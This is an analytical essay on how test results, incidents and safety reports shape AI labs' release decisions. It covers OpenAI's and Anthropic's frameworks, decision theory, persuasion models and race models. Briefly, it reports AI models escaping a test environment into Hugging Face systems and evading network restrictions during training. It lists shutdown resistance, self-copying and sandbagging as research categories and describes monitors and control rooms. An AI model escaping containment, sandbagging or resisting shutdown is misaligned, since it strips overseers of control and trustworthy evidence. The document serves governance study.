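# How internal risk evidence influences deployment decisions at AI labs

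## Who decides on a release, and what information reaches them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one for danger before releasing it. Testers check, for instance, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. They report their findings, colleagues weigh these against the protections the company has built, and someone with authority over the business decides whether to release the model, when, and to whom. Since 2023 the leading companies have published documents, usually called safety frameworks, that describe these steps. Outsiders do some of the testing, but much of it stays within the companies (Kumari, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, November 2026).

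OpenAI went through these steps with a model called Astra in August 2026. Its testers had found large advances in cybersecurity and coding. Based on those results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company called the finding preliminary but paused all Astra activity that did not meet tighter security rules. After more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1 in its *Path to Astra*. Under the company's rules, testers report a finding like this to a group of internal advisers, who pass it to the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated.

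The *release decision* covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model or feature available, including to the company's own staff (*internal deployment*). The *decision-maker* is the person or body whose approval a release needs. An *adviser*, such as a safety team, internal advisory group or outside evaluator, assesses risk and makes recommendations but does not decide. *Risk evidence* includes test results, incident records, expert judgements and written arguments about the harm a release could cause. It is *pivotal* if the decision-maker would have chosen differently without it. A *capability threshold* is a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or hold back. A *blocking evaluation* is a test that a model or feature must pass before release; staff only record the results of other tests.

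### The chain at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the main rules. They cover only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. They focus on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that accelerates AI research. The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. They also apply to an agent meant only for staff if it substantially advances what AI systems can do, and to an existing model if its conditions of use change a great deal, for example because OpenAI wants to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

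The process begins with automated tests. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a variant that almost never refuses a request, and run it at its strongest settings with the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a finished model. For each test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is the score at which it will suspect that the model has become dangerous.

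At OpenAI, staff compile the scores and notes on how to interpret them into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the SAG as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive research into the same question.

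If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. Staff use it to list the ways the harm could occur, match each one to a protection, give evidence of how well the protection works, estimate the remaining risk, and note the limits of their information. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evaluation of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes others. It can also propose different conditions of release. OpenAI adds that the group will try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is a reasonable request, but it favors the narrow remedy when a broad one and a narrow one both look defensible.

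The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

The SAG cannot veto a release. OpenAI says that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster". The group advises leadership, which also appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decision and its reasoning. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An executive can still overrule the SAG, but this is probably harder to do when the recommendation is on file and colleagues can ask about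 it.

The board, and in particular its Safety and Security Committee, oversees leadership. The committee can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" where necessary. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, wrote that the committee "supposedly" holds an effective right of approval over the corporation's actions, which would include halting a release. A right of approval is stronger than a power to reverse, because a model cannot be released until the committee agrees. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive can release a model without the board's agreement, and the board has to step in to reverse the decision.

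In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal duties in California and the European Union. The company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and refers readers to it for details of who decides. The newer document commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It covers harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's, so a risk too small for that framework can still require a written justification. It also assigns oversight of these risks for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

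### Anthropic and the others

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff who tested a model wrote a report explaining why they believed it was safely below the relevant threshold and making recommendations on deployment. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for making sure the company follows the policy, and the two of them decided whether to release the model. If they chose to release it, they first had to share the decision, the report and any feedback on the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the right to elect directors.

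Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the release decision, whereas membership in OpenAI's SAG does not give anyone a share in it. Anthropic's board and the Trust, however, received the decision after it had been made, and the policy did not separately require their approval. Their leverage came from their general powers over the company.

The remaining companies' 2025 frameworks gave less detail on this point. When a Google DeepMind model approached a capability level the company had marked as critical, Google governance bodies such as the AGI Safety Council had to review and approve the plan for dealing with it. Microsoft's staff submitted an assessment and a recommendation, in which they had to argue, among other things, that the model's benefits outweighed the remaining risk. The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, then approved or refused deployment.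 Meta left the judgement to senior decision-makers, who drew on the work of internal and external researchers. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for a particular danger, but said little about who approves a launch.

| Company and text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee for oversight | Scope and results of tests, reasons for the decision, and safeguards for models beyond the High level |
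| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write the capability report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate step; board and Trust see the decision before release | Summaries of the reports, without sensitive details |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Testing and safety teams | Internal councils | Not specified | Model cards and capability results |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Not specified beyond general board oversight | Capabilities, limits and risk classification |
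| Meta, 2025 | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Not specified | Model cards and research papers |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Model cards |

Companies revise these texts on their own authority, so a role described in 2025 may have changed since. "Not specified" means that the company has not said publicly when someone would reverse a decision. Any board can still overrule its executives under ordinary company law.

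In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The governance criteria included whether a company had a protocol for go/no-go decisions and a management-level risk committee. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

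The grades measure what companies have written down, so a firm with good habits but a short document would score badly. But the written protocol matters more for release decisions than it might elsewhere, because a safety team that wants to object at the last minute is in a much better position if it can point to a written procedure. I think the 52% figure is more interesting, because companies could reach it by copying one another.

 

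### What lands on the decision-maker's desk

The capability tests already described appear in the file most regularly, because OpenAI runs them on every covered model. Deep dives are rarer and tend to give an executive more information. OpenAI's examples include red-teaming, in which human experts try to make the model do harm; consultations with specialists; and laboratory studies in which outside parties check whether a model helps with biological work.

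Red-team findings also inform the judgement on safeguards. The useful measures are how much time and money a tester needed to get past the protections, how long engineers took to close a hole once they knew of it, and what share of the planted attacks the monitoring caught. A count of refused requests measures none of these. In a paper of November 13, 2026, which Kumari summarises, Anthropic made the related criticism that tests built on single prompts, and refusal rates in general, may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can change the context step by step until the model provides what it refused at the start. An executive who sees only a high refusal rate may therefore have a more favourable view of the safeguards than the testers would defend.

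The SAG may ask experts, such as biologists, for an independent opinion on the evidence, but it is not required to. OpenAI notes that these experts need not know much about AI. Their opinion is one part of the material the SAG considers.

Incident records come from models already in use or in training. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI collects them from automated monitoring, employees who raise concerns, user complaints, regulators and the press. Staff then sort the reports by severity, investigate causes, and determine whether the law requires the company to notify an authority. User trials provide similar evidence on a smaller scale. OpenAI can release a model to a small group first, watch for abuse, and use what it learns to decide whether to widen access.

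Labs summarise their risk evidence in writing. A *risk report* is a company's account of the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and its reasons for going ahead. A *system card*, published with a model, describes the tests and often the release decision. OpenAI promises to include in its public disclosures any context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy", but it reserves the right to redact or summarise, so outside readers see what the company has selected.

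### Which findings can stop a release

No single test score in OpenAI's framework blocks a release. A score above the indicative threshold is a reason to suspect danger, and the SAG then makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the test was. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, this is because some tests are more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. A model that fails an easy version of a task will not manage the hard one, so failure can help rule out that the model has reached a dangerous level, but success on the easy version proves much less. OpenAI says it has handled this uncertainty cautiously by treating some models as having reached the dangerous level when it could not show that they hadn't, as it did at first with Astra.

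OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgment. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, and leadership then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The commitment therefore stops a release only if leadership concludes that the safeguards are insufficient, or if the board intervenes.

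Other findings reach the file without a threshold attached. OpenAI keeps a list of "Research Categories", which includes a model's ability to act alone over long periods, to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to underperform on purpose during tests (sandbagging). None of these can by itself trigger the High or Critical rules, but they can change how staff interpret the other results. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability. Evidence about harmful manipulation has even less influence on the release decision. OpenAI's 2026 document counts it among the systemic risks, but the company believes that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand, so executives have little to weigh at launch.

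The closest thing to an automatic stop operates during training, well before anyone asks for a launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces. Automated investigators then examine suspicious cases. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity without first having to persuade the chief executive.

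OpenAI extended this monitoring after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring at the time did not cover all training and testing with tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was not running on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Staff decide where to look partly by how dangerous they already believe a model to be. If they guess too low, they never collect the evidence that would correct them, and the people who approve releases cannot consider it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring everything takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

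### Rules under revision

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own post, the company said it would "evolve" the document to connect the safeguards for training and deployment. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update, since OpenAI designated it Critical on September 1, when it had only announced the rewrite.

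OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was then still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out protections for research, internal deployment and external release. A summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that the company accepts that the safety-case process will slow releases. It also describes a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI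 does not appear to have released the announced rewrite or a new account of who approves a release with these posts, so the April 2025 chain of SAG, leadership and board is still the one on record.

The autumn documents do move the decision earlier. The 2025 chain centres on deployment, with earlier checks for the most dangerous models, whereas a decision-maker would have to consider a safety case for training months before there is a product to launch. OpenAI has already had to make such decisions. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on September 20, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios it had delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security. OpenAI also continued to make release decisions.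 It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, and released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

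## When risk information can change a release decision

The same executives can hold back one model and release the next, so knowing who decides is not enough to predict when a warning will change the decision. A first answer from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, is that a warning changes the decision if it raises the decision-maker's estimate of the danger enough that releasing the model no longer seems worth it.

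Suppose releasing a model brings a benefit B and holding it back brings nothing. The model is dangerous with probability p, in which case releasing it also causes a loss L. The expected value of releasing it is therefore B − pL, so the decision-maker releases the model if p is below the threshold p* = B/L.

If B is 50 and L is 1,000, in any unit of money, the tipping point is 5%. Staff estimate a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, so without further evidence the company releases it and expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30.

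Now the company runs a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Of these 114 alarms, 16 are correct, so an alarm raises p from 2% to about 14%. This is above the tipping point, so the company holds the model back. Without an alarm, p falls to about 0.5% and the company releases the model.

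Across the 1,000 models, acting on the alarms prevents 16 losses of 1,000 each and gives up 114 benefits of 50 each. The difference is 10,300, or 10.3 per model. This is the test's value of information, the most the company should pay per model to run it. A perfect test would be worth 19 per model. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, an alarm would still stop the release, but the test's value would fall to 2.7 per model.

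The value of a risk alarm comes entirely from the releases it stops. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) therefore advises testers to start with the decision the test will inform, then work out the threat, the abilities a model would need to carry it out, and the level at which those abilities become dangerous. In its running example, a decision-maker must approve or refuse a system that might help programmers without security training attack critical infrastructure. Testers who work in this order know before they start which results would matter to the decision-maker.

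### When the company bears only part of the loss

A company does not suffer all the harm that its model causes. It cannot lose more than it is worth, and the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic are mostly other people. Suppose the company bears a fifth of the loss, so that L is 200 for the company and its tipping point rises to 25%. The same alarm raises p to only 14%, so the company releases the model and expects to gain 21.9. No test result would change its decision, so the test is worth nothing to it. If we count everyone's losses, releasing after the alarm has an expected value of about −90.

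An alarm could change the release decision again if the company had to bear about 36% of the loss instead of 20%, which would lower its tipping point to 14%. A better test could also work, depending on which errors it reduced. Catching every dangerous model would raise p after an alarm only to 17%, because most alarms would still be false. Cutting false alarms from 10% of safe models to just under 5% would raise p above 25%. A second alarm from an equally accurate test, with errors independent of the first test's, would raise p to about 57%. A safety team whose executives keep dismissing its alarms may therefore do better to reduce false positives than to look for more dangers.

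### A cheaper response than stopping

Suppose the company can do more than release the model or hold it back. It can also install a fix, such as a stronger filter on dangerous requests, which costs 5 and removes 80% of the risk. The company still bears only a fifth of the loss. Without the test, it would release the model as is, which is worth 46, compared with 44.2 with the fix. After an alarm, releasing the model as is is worth only 21.9, compared with 39.4 with the fix. The alarm therefore changes the company's decision, even though it would never have led the company to cancel the launch.

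The fix creates a second, much lower tipping point at p = 3.1%, above which the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. An adviser who could not persuade the executives that the danger exceeds 25% might well persuade them that it exceeds 3.1%.

| Share of the loss and options | Choice without the test | Choice after an alarm | Value of the test to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it; release or hold back | Release (30) | Hold back (0) | 10.3 |
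| A fifth; release or hold back | Release (46) | Release (21.9) | 0 |
| A fifth; a fix is also available | Release as is (46) | Fix, then release (39.4) | 2.0 |
| All of it; a fix is also available | Fix, then release (41) | Fix, then release (16.9) | 1.2 |

In the last row, a company that bears the whole loss would install the fix even without a test, so an alarm doesn't change its decision. The test is worth 1.2 only because a clean result lets the company skip the fix. A warning may therefore have no visible effect either because the executives were reckless or because they were already being careful.

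In the third row, the company gains 2.0 from the test. If the benefit of 50 is the same for society as for the company, society as a whole gains 12.2, because the fix also protects people whose losses the company ignores. A company that budgets by its own gains will therefore spend too little on testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of what such tests can reveal, notes that they receive little funding compared with the building of more capable models.

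The company may also be able to change who gets the model first, as labs have done in several restricted releases. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game in which a lab chooses its release strategy and a defender and an attacker then use the model against each other. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only has to develop an exploit, so giving both sides the model at the same time speeds up the attacker more. Giving it to the defender first restores some of the defender's lead, and the lab does this in 80–95% of the simulated cases. The inputs came from language models acting as an expert panel, so I would read that range as a check on the game's assumptions, not a forecast of what labs will do. The paper does not resolve how to bring the lab's private losses from delay into line with the losses to society.

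### Four conditions for influence

Evidence changes a release only when four conditions hold. The decision-maker must believe the evidence, it must arrive while the decision is still open, it must move p across a tipping point, and the decision-maker must have an acceptable alternative.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a mismatch in timing in one company's deployment. Over five months, evaluators produced findings every two weeks, but engineers changed the production system only three times. The paper argues that an evaluation has value only if a repair depends on it, and in this case repairs seemed scarcer than information. It acknowledges that a policy of bundling many changes into a few updates would have produced the same record. Either way, a team in this position gains little by testing more often.

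Evidence can also go out of date. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that a system tested under restricted access may pose different risks once a company connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. A 2% probability from the original test is weak evidence of the risk under the new conditions. Decision-makers can also override accurate results because of other priorities, according to the paper. In the worked example, a company that bears a fifth of the loss overrides the results even though it understands the evidence correctly.

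### What the example leaves out

The 2% is a judgement, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it. Two executives can therefore agree completely about the test and still disagree about the release. An executive who starts from 0.5% will reach only 3.9% after an alarm, and will release the model even if the company bears the full loss. One who starts from 10% will hold the model back unless the test comes out clean, which lowers p to 2.4%.

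The example also treats the company as a single person. Executives have their own gains and losses, which can shift the tipping point in either direction. A bonus for launching on time raises B for the person who signs off. Personal liability for a foreseeable disaster raises L, and could lead a chief executive to act on an alarm even when the company's share of the loss is too small to justify doing so.

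Reputation has a similar effect. Releasing a dangerous model looks worse if a written warning turns up afterwards, so an executive expects to lose more by ignoring a risk report once it has been written. This helps the adviser who has already written one, but it also gives the executive a reason not to ask for one.

Repeated false alarms may also lead executives to distrust the test or the people who run it, even if acting on every alarm is right on average. Of the 114 alarms in the example, 98 are false, so a company that acts on them all holds back about six safe models for each dangerous one. The executives see the revenue lost from the six safe models but not the disaster they avoided. An adviser who expects many more launches may therefore keep quiet about a borderline case to save credibility for a worse one. This is sensible for the adviser but deprives the executives of evidence.

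### Why executives discount advisers with known leanings

In the worked example the chief executive sees the test result directly, but in practice someone reports it, and that person usually has a stake in the decision. Suppose the chief executive bears the full loss, with a tipping point of 5%, but thinks there is an even chance that the safety team would raise an alarm whatever the test found. The chief executive then expects an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones. An alarm therefore raises p only to 3.2%, and the release goes ahead. Even a suspicion of about 26% is enough to stop the alarm from changing the decision. The team can lose its influence even if it is honest, because the chief executive cannot tell whether it is.

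Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what happens when a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The message is free to send and the receiver cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. If the two want different things, the sender reveals only which of a few broad intervals the truth falls in.

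Suppose a model's danger lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The chief executive wants a level of caution equal to the danger, while the adviser wants 0.1 more than that. If the chief executive took the adviser's numbers at face value, the adviser would add 0.1 to them. The chief executive would learn to subtract it, the adviser would add more, and exact numbers would become uninformative. The adviser can still convey some information with two words, using "low" for danger below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The chief executive responds with caution of 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high". An adviser who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 would like caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so the adviser never gains by using the wrong word. If the adviser wanted 0.25 more caution than the chief executive, even these two words would become useless.

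The adviser in this example cannot convey the difference between a danger of 0.4 and one of 0.9, even though both the adviser and the decision-maker would benefit from doing so. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that reports become more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. A safety team that has objected to every launch may have been right each time, but executives will learn less from its next objection than from the same objection by someone who usually approves.

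When executives can check a safety team's evidence themselves, the team's leanings matter much less to how they read it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A safety team's opinion that a model is dangerously good at hacking is close to cheap talk, but executives can verify a log of the model breaking into a test server. The team could still leave out the logs of failed attempts. If the executives know how many attempts there were, they can ask for the missing logs and treat a refusal as a bad sign.

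### How launch owners can mislead with honest tests

Launch owners, the managers responsible for releasing a product, have their own biases. They can leave unwelcome results out of a report, but even if they hide nothing, they can influence a decision by choosing which tests to run. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* describes choosing tests this way as a common means for people inside organisations to influence decision-makers.

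The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both initially believe that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its result truthfully. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants. The judge knows how the investigation was designed, but no other response to its result would serve the judge better.

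The same thing can happen at an AI company. Suppose an alarm has raised p to 14% at a company that bears the full loss, so the chief executive intends to hold the model back. A launch owner proposes a follow-up test and promises to report the outcome whatever it is. A perfect test would clear only the safe models, which make up 86% of such models. The launch owner could instead choose a test that clears all the safe models and about 32% of the dangerous ones. Exactly 5% of the cleared models would then be dangerous, which is the most the chief executive will accept, so about 90% of the models would be released. On average, the chief executive does no better with this test than by holding every model back, so the test is worth nothing to them, whereas a perfect test would have been worth about 43.

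Safety teams could do this too. If p is 2% before any test, a team that wanted to stop as many releases as possible would choose a test that flagged every dangerous model and about 39% of the safe ones. A flagged model would then have exactly a 5% chance of being dangerous, which is the chief executive's tipping point. If the chief executive chose to stop releases at that point, the team could stop 40% of them.

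Kamenica and Gentzkow also identify two conditions for the sender to benefit from this kind of persuasion: the receiver must not already be planning to do what the sender wants, and small changes in belief must not change the receiver's choice. A launch owner whose model is about to be approved therefore has no reason to ask for another test, and is likely to want one only after an alarm. They also find that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much information passes between them, the opposite of the result for cheap talk. A launch owner who shares the safety team's goals will therefore not necessarily choose informative tests.

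Real launch owners do not make this calculation, and they rarely know a test's error rates well enough to try. But they do choose between an easy and a hard version of a test, or decide how many hours of red-teaming are enough, and each choice affects how often a dangerous model passes. Drug companies have to submit a trial's design to regulators in advance, and medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to bury a bad result, but it does not by itself solve the problem Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, because their prosecutor reports everything and the bias lies in the design. Someone other than the launch owner has to choose the test, or at least approve it, to address that bias.

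### What rivals change

A company's benefit from releasing a model, and the loss it causes by doing so, depend on what its competitors do. Suppose that holding a model back while a rival releases one would cost the company 30 in lost customers. Releasing is then worth 80 more than holding back, and with the full loss of 1,000 the tipping point rises from 5% to 8%. Now suppose instead that half of the harm would happen anyway because the rival's model is just as dangerous. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that this release adds, is then half as large, and the tipping point is 10%. Either argument alone leaves the tipping point below the 14% risk that follows an alarm, so the company would still hold the model back. Together they raise it to 16%, so an executive who accepts both of these moderate arguments would release the model despite the alarm.

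*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal treatment of such pressure. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

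The result depends on what the teams know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all the teams choose the same safety level: µ divided by e times the number of teams, or full safety if that comes to more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones cut safety to make up for their weakness. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a narrow lead it has to cut safety to stay ahead. The formulas give these chances of disaster for three sets of values:

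| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In each row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. More information does not always increase the risk, however. In the middle row, sharing everyone's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Adding teams usually raises the risk, and lower enmity always reduces it.

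The model does not support the conclusion that labs should test less or keep their test results to themselves, because no one in it receives risk evidence. Its teams learn about capability, meaning their chance of winning. They already know how likely their own AI is to cause a disaster, because they choose that probability themselves. At a real lab, one test often provides both kinds of information. Executives who see a high score on a hacking test learn that their AI may be dangerous and that it is ahead, and any rival who reads the system card also learns that it is ahead.

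*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later used a related model of states racing for a dangerous military technology and found that learning about rivals has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to take risks. Races also tend to be more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, so whether openness helps depends on how close the competitors are and how much a small lead improves their chances of winning.

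Assumptions about who bears the loss in a disaster also matter. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in the original model every company gets zero if there is a disaster, whichever of them caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which, at least in the basic version, the risk falls on the developers who cut corners. Actual harms probably fall between these cases, and some would mostly hit people outside the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into impatience, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. Making a company pay for the harm it causes would address only the hazard to others.

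Other critics doubt that holding back is as damaging as the race model implies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common description of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries choosing between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds conditions under which self-interest favours a moratorium. Both papers deal with much larger stakes than one product launch, but releasing a model can also make a rival more likely to release its own. The 30 in lost customers was based on the assumption that the rival would release its model regardless. If the rival is waiting to see what the company does, the loss may be much smaller.

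Some evidence suggests that weaker competitors take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect among human participants in a simplified race. This is modest evidence about AI companies, because playing a game for an experimenter is very different from running a company with a safety team and a board. The effect may also depend on the competitor and the rivalry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable, but a capable state in a hostile rivalry may use it sooner.

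The largest change in recent models is that players can watch and respond to each other over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone chooses once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, they never have to coordinate over time. In that paper's own model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if the others do. If the companies cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing while it waits for the others to give up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise reports that in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace, so in both models information about rivals can reduce the danger.

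These newer models seem closer to the situation of today's labs, which make release decisions every few months and react to one another's launches. They also show why it matters that outsiders often have not seen a company's most capable AI system. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose whether to pause or race, and each sees the other's internal progress only after a deployment lag. An executive who holds a system back because of a safety report may want competitors to do the same, but during that lag they cannot see the system being held back.

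## Setting thresholds and the burden of proof before the results arrive

On the day of a launch, almost every number in the worked example is open to argument. An executive who wants to release a model after an alarm can argue that holding it back would lose customers or that a rival's model is equally dangerous. Both claims may be true, but the executive makes them after learning which answers would allow the launch.

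A company can settle some of these questions by writing a rule before anyone knows the results. Staff agree what level of ability would be dangerous, and how the company will respond, while no particular launch depends on the answer. When the results arrive, the safety team only has to show that the model has reached that level, without arguing again about whether a month's delay is justified.

The rule helps only if the company loses something by breaking it. In the example, a company that bears a fifth of the loss still expects to gain 21.9 by releasing the model after an alarm. It would release the model anyway if breaking its own published rule meant losing 10, through reduced trust or departing staff, but not if it meant losing 30. The company could also rewrite the rule first, and if it would lose less than 21.9 by doing so, the rule would not stop the release.

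Rules also give staff a deadline. Engineers who know that the next model may cross a threshold can start building safeguards before they need them, and executives have a reason to pay for the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this effect a "forcing function" and counts it among the successes of earlier versions.

### The four parts of a usable rule

A usable rule needs a defined capability, a test for it, a consequence, and instructions for handling inconclusive results. The table shows two rules that companies have applied. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

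| Part of the rule | Anthropic on CBRN weapons, May 2025 | OpenAI on Critical cyber capability, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Significant help to people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using such weapons | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on protected targets given only a broad goal |
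| Test | Proxy tasks and sessions with expert red-teamers | Benchmarks and expert assessments |
| Consequence | Stronger safeguards against misuse and theft | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
| Inconclusive result | Add the safeguards unless staff can show that the model is well below the threshold | Tighten security and pause work that falls short of it while testing continues |

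The definitions leave room for judgement because someone has to decide what counts as "significant" help or "many" systems. A fixed test score would leave less room, and Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a fixed safety buffer between current models and the threshold, because it said the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. These are good reasons, but the changes left more to the judgement of the people involved at launch.

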